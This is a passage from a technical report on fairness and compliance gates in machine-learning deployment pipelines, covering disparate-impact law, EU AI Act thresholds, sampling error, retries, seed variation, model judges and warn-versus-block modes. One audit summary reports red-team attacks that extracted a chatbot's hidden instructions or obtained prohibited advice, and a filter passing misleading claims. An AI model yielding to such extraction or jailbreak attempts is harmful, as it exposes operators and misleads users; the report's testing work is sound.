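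The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability since 2025. Executive Order 14281 set a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close most pending investigations based on disparate impact. The legal publisher Mondaq reported that the people who had complained could still sue privately.

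On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said in its announcement that a claimant must now prove that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and must identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less unequal results. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the employment agencies dispute the opinion, arguing that the Supreme Court has for years treated Title VII's bans on disparate impact and on intentional discrimination as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

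The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to them from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of their interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Anyone who cites the guidelines as the source of a threshold will need to check whether the final rescission has been issued. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability will remain even then. That liability is in the text of Title VII, which only Congress can amend.

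The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and for decades its implementing regulation, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test" for practices with discriminatory results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test, effective July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the change in court (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027. Disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, 2026). The Fair Housing Act matters most to mortgage lenders, so a lender that makes only personal loans would look mainly to state law.

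Measurement is still useful after these changes. The law firm Ogletree distinguishes adverse-impact analysis, a statistical method, from disparate impact, a theory of liability. Data about unequal outcomes can also help to prove intentional discrimination. But the changes make it riskier to close a gap after a failed gate by giving women and men different cut-offs, because that deliberately treats people differently by sex, which the law still forbids.

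### Fixed limits and moving baselines

A fixed threshold compares the metric with a set number, such as 0.10. A baseline-relative threshold limits the change from an earlier model, for example by requiring that the gap grow by no more than 0.02. A model can fail the fixed threshold but pass the relative one because it improves on its predecessor, as March's would if February's gap was 0.16. If the gap instead jumps from 0.02 to 0.08, the model passes the fixed threshold but fails the relative one.

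A relative limit fails when the baseline moves with every retraining. Suppose the first model has no gap, and the gap grows by 0.01 at each retraining. If the lender compares each new model with the previous one, the change is always 0.01 and every model passes, even though the gap reaches 0.10 after ten retrainings. The table shows whether each model would pass under three different rules.

| Retraining | Gap | At most 0.02 above previous model | At most 0.02 above first model | At most 0.05 |
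|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 0.03 | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| 6 | 0.06 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| 10 | 0.10 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |

In the worst case, the gap could grow by the full 0.02 with each retraining and reach 0.20 after ten. In SageMaker, this can happen when a team registers new baselines automatically and approves each passing version without looking at the longer trend.

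Keeping the first model as a permanent baseline prevents the slow climb, but after two years the applicants may have changed so much that the old measurement is a poor guide to what a good model could achieve today. The lender can instead run the original model on the current test data and compare the new model with that result. It can also use both kinds of threshold, so that a model must stay below a fixed ceiling and close to a baseline that changes only when a named person approves the change. If the baseline could move only downwards, one measurement that was low by chance would set a standard that later models fail for no good reason.

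### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit assessment, to choose their metrics and thresholds before they test. Under Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, they must test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. They must do so before the system goes on the market or into service and, as appropriate, during development. The risk that remains after their safeguards must be "acceptable".

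Article 9 does not specify a metric or a number, but it requires both to be defined in advance, which rules out choosing a metric because the finished model passes it. It also does not define "probabilistic thresholds", which could plausibly mean limits with a stated confidence, such as 95% confidence that the gap is below 0.10. Other articles are equally unspecific, requiring providers to examine their data for "possible biases" and achieve "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness.

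Paul and Nandy set out to turn these phrases into numbers that an auditor can inspect and dispute. Their formula for robustness combines a fixed limit with a relative one:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_deploy is the lowest acceptable pass rate on a set of tests. The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or an official standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, δ is 3 percentage points and the floor is 85%. The threshold is then 92%. If the provider had claimed only 86%, the threshold would have been 85%, because subtracting δ gives 83%, which is below the floor.

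The formula guards against a slow decline as long as the provider doesn't rewrite its documented claim after every retraining. It also gives the provider a reason to claim less, because a lower claim makes the test easier to pass, and only the floor limits this. The software records all three inputs with their sources. It checks that the system meets the threshold and, separately, that the threshold is no lower than the floor. The second check would catch a team that had typed in a number below the floor.

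For a fairness gap, where lower is better, the lender could reverse the formula by adding a tolerance to the documented baseline gap and capping the result at a fixed ceiling. With a baseline gap of 0.04, a tolerance of 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.10, the limit would be 0.06.

### Measuring bias in generated text

A chatbot that gives financial advice doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so it has no approval rates to compare. But it might give cautious advice to women and encourage men to take risks. Paul and Nandy measure this kind of biased framing using eight features of each answer.

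| Feature | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation valence | How positive or negative the advice is, from −1 to 1 |
| Risk framing | Ratio of words about caution to words about opportunity |
| Hedging | Rate of words such as "might" and "perhaps" |
| Recommendation strength | Number of direct instructions |
| Register | Reading level, as a US school grade |
| Claim density | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
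| Qualification rate | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Numeric specificity | Explicit figures offered |

The test keeps a request the same and changes one detail about the person asking, such as age band, income bracket, nationality or implied gender. The software repeats this over many requests and checks whether any feature of the answers differs between the versions. For continuous features it uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher. For categories it uses a chi-squared test, which compares counts. Since eight tests give eight chances of a false alarm, the software applies the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each. The chatbot passes only if no feature shows a statistically significant difference.

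This rule is weak because significance depends on the number of requests as well as the size of the difference. With very many requests, a trivial difference in reading level would fail the chatbot, and with only a few, a serious difference in risk framing could pass. A limit on the size of the gap would avoid this problem. The software also reports the size of each effect, so a team could add a minimum size to the rule and fix the number of requests in advance.

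### Two systems put to the test

Paul and Nandy applied their 43 criteria to two company systems and compared the results with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. The first system was the advisory chatbot whose document collection changed every week. It answered 12,000 questions a day. The audit had confirmed eight problems, and the software found the same eight. Three concerned the document updates, the edited instructions and an incomplete risk register. The other five were:

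- **Missing logs.** The chatbot's answers were partly random, and nobody logged the setting that controlled this for each request. Two people could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, with no record to explain why.
- **Too little human review.** Staff checked 50 answers a day, or 0.4%.
- **No attack testing.** When Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks, 23% succeeded in extracting the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% in obtaining prohibited advice.
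- **Training data of unknown origin.** The company had trained the model on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs but could name the source of only 67%. The rest came from a contractor with no documented quality process.
- **No bias testing.** In 500 queries that differed only in the implied user, three of the eight features varied with the user's demographics. Risk framing and recommendation strength varied most.

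The criterion for human review can reasonably be read in two ways, which call for very different numbers of reviews. It required enough reviews to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and Paul and Nandy judged 50 a day to be far too few. If the aim is to see at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews are enough. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points may take about 370.

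Paul and Nandy report that both attack success rates exceeded τ_deploy, but their formula defines τ_deploy as a minimum pass rate. The comparison makes sense only if they converted it into a maximum rate of successful attacks. They don't give the floor, baseline or tolerance for the chatbot, so a reader cannot reproduce the verdict.

The other system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day and fell under the Act's lighter transparency rules. The software and the manual audit again agreed, each finding four problems. The generated content carried no machine-readable mark identifying it as AI-generated. Two features of the system's beauty-product descriptions varied with demographics. The company had trained the system on 18 months of old marketing copy without recording which customers or product categories dominated it. Finally, the safety filter let through 34% of 150 claims designed to be technically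 true but misleading. A gate that tested only overtly harmful text would have missed this, because the filter blocked 99.2% of such text.

For the chatbot, the software cut the work from 72 hours to 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged, so most of the saving came from gathering evidence faster. The match with two audits is encouraging, but Paul and Nandy do not report whether they fixed their criteria before they saw the auditors' findings. They acknowledge that two systems are a small sample, that their "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act, and that the eight features will miss other kinds of bias.

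Paul and Nandy expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. For stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028. The postponed duties cover two of the three problems that Paul and Nandy describe as triggering penalties, the lack of human oversight and the lack of continuous risk management. According to the law firm CMS, one reason for the delay was that technical standards and guidance were late. Providers who want to use the formula now must therefore take their floor from a published benchmark and defend that choice themselves.

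## False alarms, missed failures and unstable verdicts

A gate measures the gap between groups in a test set, but applicants are affected by the gap among everyone the model will assess. Because the test set is only a sample, the two gaps differ, and the gate can block a model that meets the requirement (a false block) or pass one that breaks it (a missed failure). How often each error happens depends mainly on how many people from each group are in the test set.

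### The standard error of a gap

The standard error describes how much a measured gap typically varies from one random test set to another. For the difference between two groups' rates, it is

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is a group's rate of positive predictions and n is the number of people in it. The March model approved 75% of 600 people in group A and 62% of 400 people in group B, so

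SE = √(0.1875/600 + 0.2356/400) = 0.030

An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap will contain the true gap about 95% of the time. For March, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.19, which includes the 0.10 threshold. The model failed its check, but its true gap could be 0.08. If the true gap were exactly 0.10, about one test set in six would give a measured gap of 0.13 or more.

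The equalized odds difference is noisier because each of its rates is calculated from only part of a group. The March model's gap in false positive rates, 0.04, is based on only 270 applicants who would default. Its standard error is 0.05, which is larger than the gap.

Comparing more groups also makes false alarms more likely, because the demographic parity difference is the highest group's rate minus the lowest's. Suppose a model would approve exactly half of each of five groups, and the test set has 100 people from each. The measured rates will vary around 50%, and the difference between the highest and lowest will average about 0.12, compared with 0.06 for two groups. A lender that compares all five groups with a limit of 0.10 would therefore block this model more often than not, even though its true approval rates are equal.

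### A published gate with 61 patients

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, by Hossain, Khan and colleagues, describes a fairness gate in enough detail to estimate its error rates. The model predicts heart disease, and the main dataset has 303 patients from Cleveland. The team split them 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, each with the same mix of sex and diagnosis. The pipeline blocks deployment if the demographic parity difference or the equalized odds difference between women and men exceeds 0.05 on the validation set.

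After the first model failed, the team gave more weight to patients whose sex was less common among people with the same diagnosis, and retrained.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 | Block |
| Reweighted | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 | Pass |

The pipeline's initial audit allows a parity difference of up to 0.1, but its gate allows only 0.05. Hossain and colleagues report a gap of 0.07 for the model in production, which would pass the audit but fail the gate. They describe the model as compliant, although their abstract gives the production gap as 0.05 or less.

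The baseline's two scores are also hard to reconcile. About 55% of the men in this dataset have heart disease, compared with about 26% of the women. When error rates are equal, the parity difference is the difference in disease rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), as in the previous section. Even a perfect model would have a parity difference of only about 0.30, and one with 88% accuracy would have roughly 0.23. The audit took place before training, so it may have measured the recorded diagnoses instead of a model's predictions. The equalized odds difference would then be zero because the diagnoses were compared with themselves.

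The reweighted model has the opposite problem. If the disease rates differ by 0.30, a model with gaps of 0.04 and 0.03 can have a TPR at most about 0.23 above its FPR. This limits its accuracy to about 65%, but the paper reports 86%. All the figures could be right if they came from different sets of patients, or if the evaluation used weights that made the disease rates equal, but the paper mentions neither.

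**Error rates.** Hossain and colleagues don't estimate how often their gate is wrong, but the standard-error formula gives an approximate answer. The public dataset contains 97 women and 206 men, so a 20% split has about 61 patients, roughly 20 women and 41 men. If the model predicts disease for about half of each group, then

SE = √(0.25/20 + 0.25/41) = 0.14

which is almost three times the limit of 0.05. The table applies the same calculation to larger samples, looking only at the parity check.

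| People in the validation set | Standard error | Chance of blocking a model with no true gap | Chance of passing a model with a true gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 women, 41 men | 0.136 | 71% | 16% |
| 100 per group | 0.071 | 48% | 8% |
| 300 per group | 0.041 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 770 per group | 0.025 | 5% | Almost none |

With 61 patients, the gate would block most models that treat women and men identically. The reweighted model's pass is equally uncertain because the interval around its 0.04 gap runs from about −0.23 to 0.31. The equalized odds check is even less reliable because only about five women in the split have heart disease, so one wrong prediction among them changes their true positive rate by 20 percentage points, four times the limit.

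The same gate is much more reliable on the study's largest dataset, which has 70,000 records. A 20% split would hold 14,000 people, and the standard error would be about 0.009. The models tested on this dataset had parity differences between 0.011 and 0.021, well below the limit. A team that reuses a threshold on a new dataset therefore needs to recalculate the error rates, even if the threshold still makes sense.

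A model whose true gap equals the limit passes about half the time, even with thousands of people in each group, and a larger sample would not remove this uncertainty.

### Many checks and the share of correct blocks

Most pipelines run more than one check. If a model meets every requirement and each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

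1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Checks that share a test set are usually not independent. This tends to make the chance of at least one false alarm lower than it would be with independent checks, but the chance still grows with every check the team adds.

The probability that a block is correct depends on the share of candidates that are defective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a true gap of 0.15 and the other 900 have none. The table shows the effect of a limit of 0.05.

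| Gate | Defective models it blocks (of 100) | Sound models it blocks (of 900) | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 women, 41 men | 84 | 643 | 12% |
| 770 per group | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 770 per group, plus 19 other checks | 100 | 577 | 15% |

In the first row, a blocked model has a 12% chance of being defective, compared with 10% for an untested model. The gate in the third row is almost as bad, although each of its checks is good on its own, so developers have little reason to trust either gate.

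The usual correction for multiple checks is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each is allowed a rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the overall rate back to about 5%. This correction requires more data or leads to more missed failures. To keep the limit at 0.05, the lender would need about 1,830 people per group instead of 770. With only 770, it would have to let measured gaps of up to 0.077 pass. The Holm correction that Paul and Nandy use gives the same protection against false alarms with slightly fewer missed failures.

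This correction suits gates that block on evidence of a violation. Some gates instead require evidence of compliance on every check. A defective model can pass such a gate only if the check for its defect is wrong, so adding checks increases false blocks but not missed failures.

### Confidence bounds and a third verdict

A gate can compare the threshold with the whole interval instead of the measured gap alone:

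- If the upper end of the interval is at or below the limit, the model passes.
- If the lower end is above the limit, the model fails.
- If the limit lies between them, the verdict is "not enough data".

The March model gets the third verdict, because 0.10 lies between 0.07 and 0.19. If the measured gap stayed at 0.13, the lender would need about 3,850 applicants instead of 1,000 to show that the true gap exceeds 0.10.

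Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a gate whose checks return "True", "False" or "Unknown". The team using it decides in advance how the pipeline treats "Unknown". An unknown result blocks the model in "fp-free" mode, which protects against missed failures, and lets it through in "fn-free" mode, which protects against false blocks. (A "positive" here is a pass.) Their users typically chose fn-free for a check meant to catch obviously bad models, and fp-free when each new version had to be better than the last. The software handles accuracy and changes in predictions, but not fairness metrics.

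Proving that a model complies takes a lot of data. If the model has no true gap, the lender would need about 2,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 0.05. For an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, each additional trial also costs money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, one round of testing would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper's own experiments were far cheaper, at $227 for 7,605 trials. A sequential test, which reviews the evidence after each trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way, cut the number of trials by 78%.

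In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise fixed thresholds for treating a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They trained and audited models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Using a limit of 0.1, they found a violation for one small group in roughly half the splits.

The method uses the standard error when each of four categories has at least 30 people: positive and negative predictions, inside and outside the group. If any category has fewer, it switches to a Bayesian calculation, which adds one to each of the four counts and draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the results. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps forms the interval.

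Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can show that the model disadvantages it.

Like Paul and Nandy's test for biased framing, the test of Ferrara and colleagues checks whether a difference exists, not whether it exceeds a limit. A gate can avoid this weakness by ignoring the test result and comparing the method's intervals with the lender's limit.

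A minimum group size is simpler, and it prevents results like Narla's, where an equalized odds difference of 1.000 fell to 0.296 once the smallest groups were excluded. But a minimum of 30 only prevents the worst distortions. With 30 people in one group and thousands in the other, the standard error is still about 0.09, so only gaps above roughly 0.18 can be distinguished from zero. Dropping small groups also leaves their members without protection. The lender can instead combine several months of applicants, if the same model scored them all, and report "not enough data" until the group is large enough.

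### Retrying until a pass

Developers are tempted to rerun a check that fails or is inconclusive. A simple loan model rerun on the same data will normally get the same result, so a retry helps only if something changes, such as the random split. On the 61-patient gate, a model with a true gap of 0.15 has a 16% chance of passing each time. If each attempt uses a new sample of patients, the model's chance of passing at least once is 58% in five attempts and 83% in ten. Repeated splits of the same 303 patients overlap, so the real figures would differ somewhat, but each retry still makes the gate easier to pass.

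Some retries are legitimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a defect in the software from a fault in the system that tests it, such as a timeout. It recommends recording the exact versions of the software, checker and environment with each verdict. The lender could allow a rerun if the evaluation job crashes before producing a metric. Once a metric exists, the result should count. The log should keep every attempt.

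Agents behave differently from run to run, so repeated trials can be part of the check. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, under which a test case passes only if all k trials succeed. For safety rules, every case must pass. An agent that breaks a rule in one attempt out of ten would pass a single trial 90% of the time but all five of five trials only 59% of the time. If developers could retry up to five times and count any success as a pass, the same agent would almost never fail.

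This strict rule works only if the grader rarely makes mistakes. With 100 test cases and five trials each, the rule would block a flawless agent more than 99% of the time if the grader wrongly reported a violation in 1% of trials.

### Identical training runs with different gaps

Training a model twice on the same data can produce different fairness gaps. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, Pham and colleagues, 2021) reports on image classifiers trained 16 times each with the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The results still differed because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes how they are rounded. With one training method, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. With another, two runs fell on either side of the 20% limit for a disparate-impact measure, at 17.9%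 and 20.4%. Other classifiers barely varied, including one whose demographic parity difference changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Changing the random seed adds more variation in fairness metrics. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traces much of this variation to the order in which the model sees the training data. It proposes measuring how much fairness varies between epochs (passes through the data) within a single run, which takes less compute than training many times.

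In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared the variation between random seeds with ordinary sampling error. They trained a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured its word error rate for different ethnic groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the seeds. The 95% interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, far too narrow to show how much a retrained model might differ.

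Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, compared with 8.3% for a deliberate change to how strongly the model compresses audio. For the gaps by age and gender, compression mattered far more than the seed. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed on most measures.

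These differences are not necessarily errors by the gate. If the lender deploys the model it tested, a gap caused by an unlucky seed is real, and the gate is right to block the model. The variation matters more when a team wants to know whether a change to its training method caused the gap. According to Ginjala and colleagues, the normalised ethnicity gap (the gap divided by the overall error rate) must differ by more than 0.30 between two single runs of their speech model to exceed the variation from seeds alone. They estimated this threshold from six runs and consider it accurate only to an order of magnitude. Seed variation also matters if the team retrains the model before production, because a pass for the first model is little evidence that the second would pass.

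Training with several seeds and choosing the fairest model can be a sound remedy. But the smallest measured gap will be partly due to luck in the test set, so the lender should check the chosen model on data that was not used to choose it. Training with five seeds takes five times the computing, which is minor for a loan model that trains in minutes but often too much for a large language model.

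A finished model can pass or fail a fairness check depending on how the computer does its arithmetic. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested this with several models, keeping the records and the cut-off fixed. One of them, a language model with 24 billion parameters, predicted whether people were employed. At high numerical precision, its demographic parity difference between women and men was 0.0567, which failed a limit of 0.05. In FP8, a lower-precision format that makes models cheaper to run, the difference was 0.0417 and the model passed.

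This does not mean that FP8 made the model fairer, because the FP8 version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu compared the two versions at the same number of selections, the FP8 version failed too. Milder changes, which affected only the calculations and not the stored model, reversed no verdicts in the main tests.

Changing the configuration reversed a pass or a fail only when the limit lay inside the sampling interval. For a smaller language model and two kinds of conventional model, reduced precision changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit and none of the other 43. A gate with a third verdict would have returned "not enough data" for the cases that changed. The lender should also run its evaluation on the same hardware and in the same number format as production.

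### Language models as graders

When a second model judges the first model's answers, its errors add to the sampling error, which can be large on its own. In the earlier example, 18 bad answers to 2,000 prompts give a rate of 0.9%, which is below the 1% limit. But even with a perfect judge, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

Model judges can also give different verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of answers, repeating each comparison ten times. He fixed the model version and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The share of verdicts that changed still ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found an average of 13.6% for two older OpenAI models at a higher temperature. He chose pairs of similar quality,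 which are the hardest to judge consistently. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 repeats.

Much of this noise averages out over a large test. In Ayyagari's study, the main judge produced the same set of top models in all ten runs, although some models in the middle of the ranking changed places. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, repeated its judgements ten times on 200 examples per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Intervals this narrow are enough to separate good models from bad ones, but they are about as wide as the typical difference between neighbours in the ranking. A gate has the same difficulty when a model's score is close to the limit.

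Repeating the test does not remove a consistent bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 15 judge models and found that Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts on one benchmark. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers being judged, Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items in that benchmark and 36.7% in a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on only 3.5% and 2.0%.

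A judge's bias is especially damaging when bad answers are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts, a true rate of 0.5%. If the judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers, it will report about 30 harmful answers, or 1.5%, and the chatbot will fail a 1% limit. Running the same judge five times, the minimum Ayyagari recommends, would not fix this. People have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some on answers it accepted, so that the team can correct the measured rate.

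### Test sets that wear out

A test set becomes less reliable as a team reuses it, because the developers learn something about the test data from every verdict. If they keep the changes that pass and drop those that fail, the model gradually adapts to those particular records, and its test score overstates how well it performs on new data.

Renggli and colleagues calculate how large a test set must be to withstand this:

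n = ( ln(M) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in the measured accuracy, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and M is the number of possibilities the guarantee has to cover. If the developers test 32 models without seeing any results, M is 32. If they see each verdict before building the next model, M is 2³², the number of possible sequences of passes and failures. Measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points with a δ of 0.0001 takes 2,536 examples if they see no results and 6,279 if they see each verdict. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 157,000 if they see each verdict.

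The software counts how often a team has used a test set and prompts the team for a new one when it reaches the limit. Developers can then use the old set freely. The team needs fewer examples if the software sends its verdicts to someone outside the development team, or if it shows developers the verdicts but requires a new test set after the first pass.

At two seconds per label, two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day. Renggli and colleagues reduce this work by labelling only the examples on which the old and new models disagree, since the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on at most 10% of examples, about 2,200 labels per new model are enough to measure that difference to within 1 percentage point.

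How soon the lender can get fresh test data depends on the metric. The demographic parity difference requires only each applicant's group and the model's prediction, so last month's applicants can serve as a new test set almost immediately. The equalized odds difference also requires knowing who repaid. If the lender defines default as 90 days of arrears, it has to wait at least three months after granting a loan to find out. It should therefore use test sets with repayment data sparingly, for example only on models that have already passed the other checks.

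## Choosing between monitoring, warning and blocking

The effect of a false alarm depends on the check's mode. In monitor mode it only adds a line to a log, in warn mode it takes up someone's time, and in block mode it holds back a sound model. A missed failure has the same effect in all three modes, because the check passes and the model goes live.

| Mode | Benefit of a correct failure verdict | Cost of running the mode | Result if nobody responds |
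|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Evidence for a later investigation | Computing and storage | The new model goes live |
| Warn | Someone has the chance to act | Time to read and investigate warnings | The new model goes live |
| Block | The model stays out of use | Delays, and staff to handle exceptions | The old model stays in use |

Some evidence suggests that monitoring alone is useful. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents, only 24 of which involved internal monitoring, and found that internal monitoring was the measure most closely associated with accountable behaviour after deployment. But with only 24 cases, we can't tell whether monitoring led to this behaviour or whether organisations that choose to monitor are more careful in general.

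### A rule for choosing between a warning and a block

The following rule is this report's own, not an industry standard. It compares the expected cost of the two modes after a check has failed, using four quantities:

- **q** is the share of the check's failures that are real, which depends on the error rates in the previous section.
- **H** is the harm that a correct block prevents.
- **D** is the cost of a false block.
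- **w** is the share of real failures that a warning alone would get fixed.

If the lender only warns, a failure does harm when it is real and nobody fixes it, so the expected loss is q(1 − w)H. If the lender blocks, it prevents that harm but pays D whenever the failure is a false alarm, so the expected loss is (1 − q)D. The lender should therefore block when

q(1 − w)H > (1 − q)D

Suppose q is 0.3, H is $100,000 and D is $10,000. If a warning gets half of the real failures fixed, warning costs 0.3 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $15,000 and blocking costs 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000, so the lender should block. If a warning gets 80% of them fixed, warning costs $6,000, which makes it slightly better than blocking.

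Solving for q gives the share of real failures at which the two modes cost the same:

q = D / (D + (1 − w)H)

This break-even share is 17% when w is 0.5 and 33% when w is 0.8. The table applies the rule to the three gates from the previous section, using the same costs and a w of 0.5.

| Gate | q | Loss with a warning | Loss with a block | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 women, 41 men | 12% | 6.0 | 8.8 | Warn |
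| 770 per group | 69% | 34.5 | 3.1 | Block |
| 770 per group, plus 19 other checks | 15% | 7.5 | 8.5 | Warn |

The fairness check in the second row is good enough to run in block mode. Adding 19 more blocking checks produces too many false alarms for the gate as a whole to stay in block mode. The lender could keep the fairness check in block mode and move the other 19 to warn mode.

A team can choose between warning and monitoring in the same way. If nobody reads the log, a warning is worth sending when qwH is greater than the cost of handling the warning. In the first example, with w at 0.5, qwH is $15,000, so the warning is worthwhile unless the investigation costs more than that.

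### What the rule leaves out

H has to be the harm of the new model minus the harm of the model that stays in use. If the model in use is a February model with a gap of 0.16, H is negative on this metric, and the lender should not block the March model even if the failure is certainly real.

The rule also treats q and w as independent, although people pay less attention to a check that is often wrong. Nirujan and colleagues cite work by Leest and colleagues on monitoring systems that produce many alerts with little guidance about their importance. Teams trust these systems less over time, and some ignore them or turn them off. If this happens with the 61-patient gate and w falls to 0.1, warning costs 0.12 × 0.9 × 100 = 10.8, compared with 8.8 for blocking, so the rule now favours a block. But 88% of the gate's failures would still be false alarms, so the team should enlarge the test set before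 it enforces anything.

Another difficulty is that false blocks and unfair models harm different people. A false block delays the lender's project, and its managers notice within days. An unfair model mainly harms applicants, who may never learn why the lender refused them. A lender that counts only its own likely fines will set H too low. Giving H a monetary value is also the wrong approach where the law forbids the model's behaviour outright.

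Finally, the rule assumes that every correct block and every heeded warning prevents all of the harm. In practice, a defective model can be blocked and then released under an exception, and if a team takes three weeks to fix a model after a warning, the model can keep making unfair decisions during that time.

### Graded modes in other software

Tools for managing servers offer similar choices. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes built-in security checks on applications that run on a cluster of servers. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* covers Gatekeeper, which applies an organisation's own rules to such a cluster. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* covers Sentinel, a system for writing policies as code. For training pipelines, Context7's *Databricks MLOps Stacks*, a machine-generated summary of a project template, lists three settings for model validation.

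| Software | Record only | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod Security Admission | `audit` | `warn` | `enforce` |
| Gatekeeper | `dryrun` | `warn` | `deny` |
| Sentinel | – | Advisory | Soft mandatory, hard mandatory |
| MLOps Stacks | `dry_run` | – | `enabled` |

By default, a new Gatekeeper rule denies requests that violate it, while a new Sentinel rule is advisory, meaning that the software only shows or logs a warning. A team that moves its rules from one to the other without setting the mode could accidentally start or stop blocking violations.

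Sentinel also has two kinds of block. Under "soft mandatory", an authorised person can override a failure, which leaves a record that they did so deliberately. Under "hard mandatory", the only way past a failure is to remove the rule. The lender's block mode, which allows exceptions, is like soft mandatory. Sentinel stores the enforcement level separately from the rule, so the lender could write one limit on the approval gap and make it advisory for one model and mandatory for another.

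The mode can also depend on where the check runs. Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper* gives the example of a new rule that blocks violations in early testing but only warns when something enters the live cluster, which limits the damage if the rule is faulty. The software project Calibrated Explanations does the reverse when testing its notebooks (documents containing runnable code). Its nightly tests report failures without blocking, but before a release a maintainer runs the same tests in blocking mode and has to resolve every failure or timeout. This block depends on the maintainer remembering to run the tests. Gatekeeper's arrangement suits a rule that hasn't yet proved reliable, while the project's suits a reliable check on work that is often unfinished until release.

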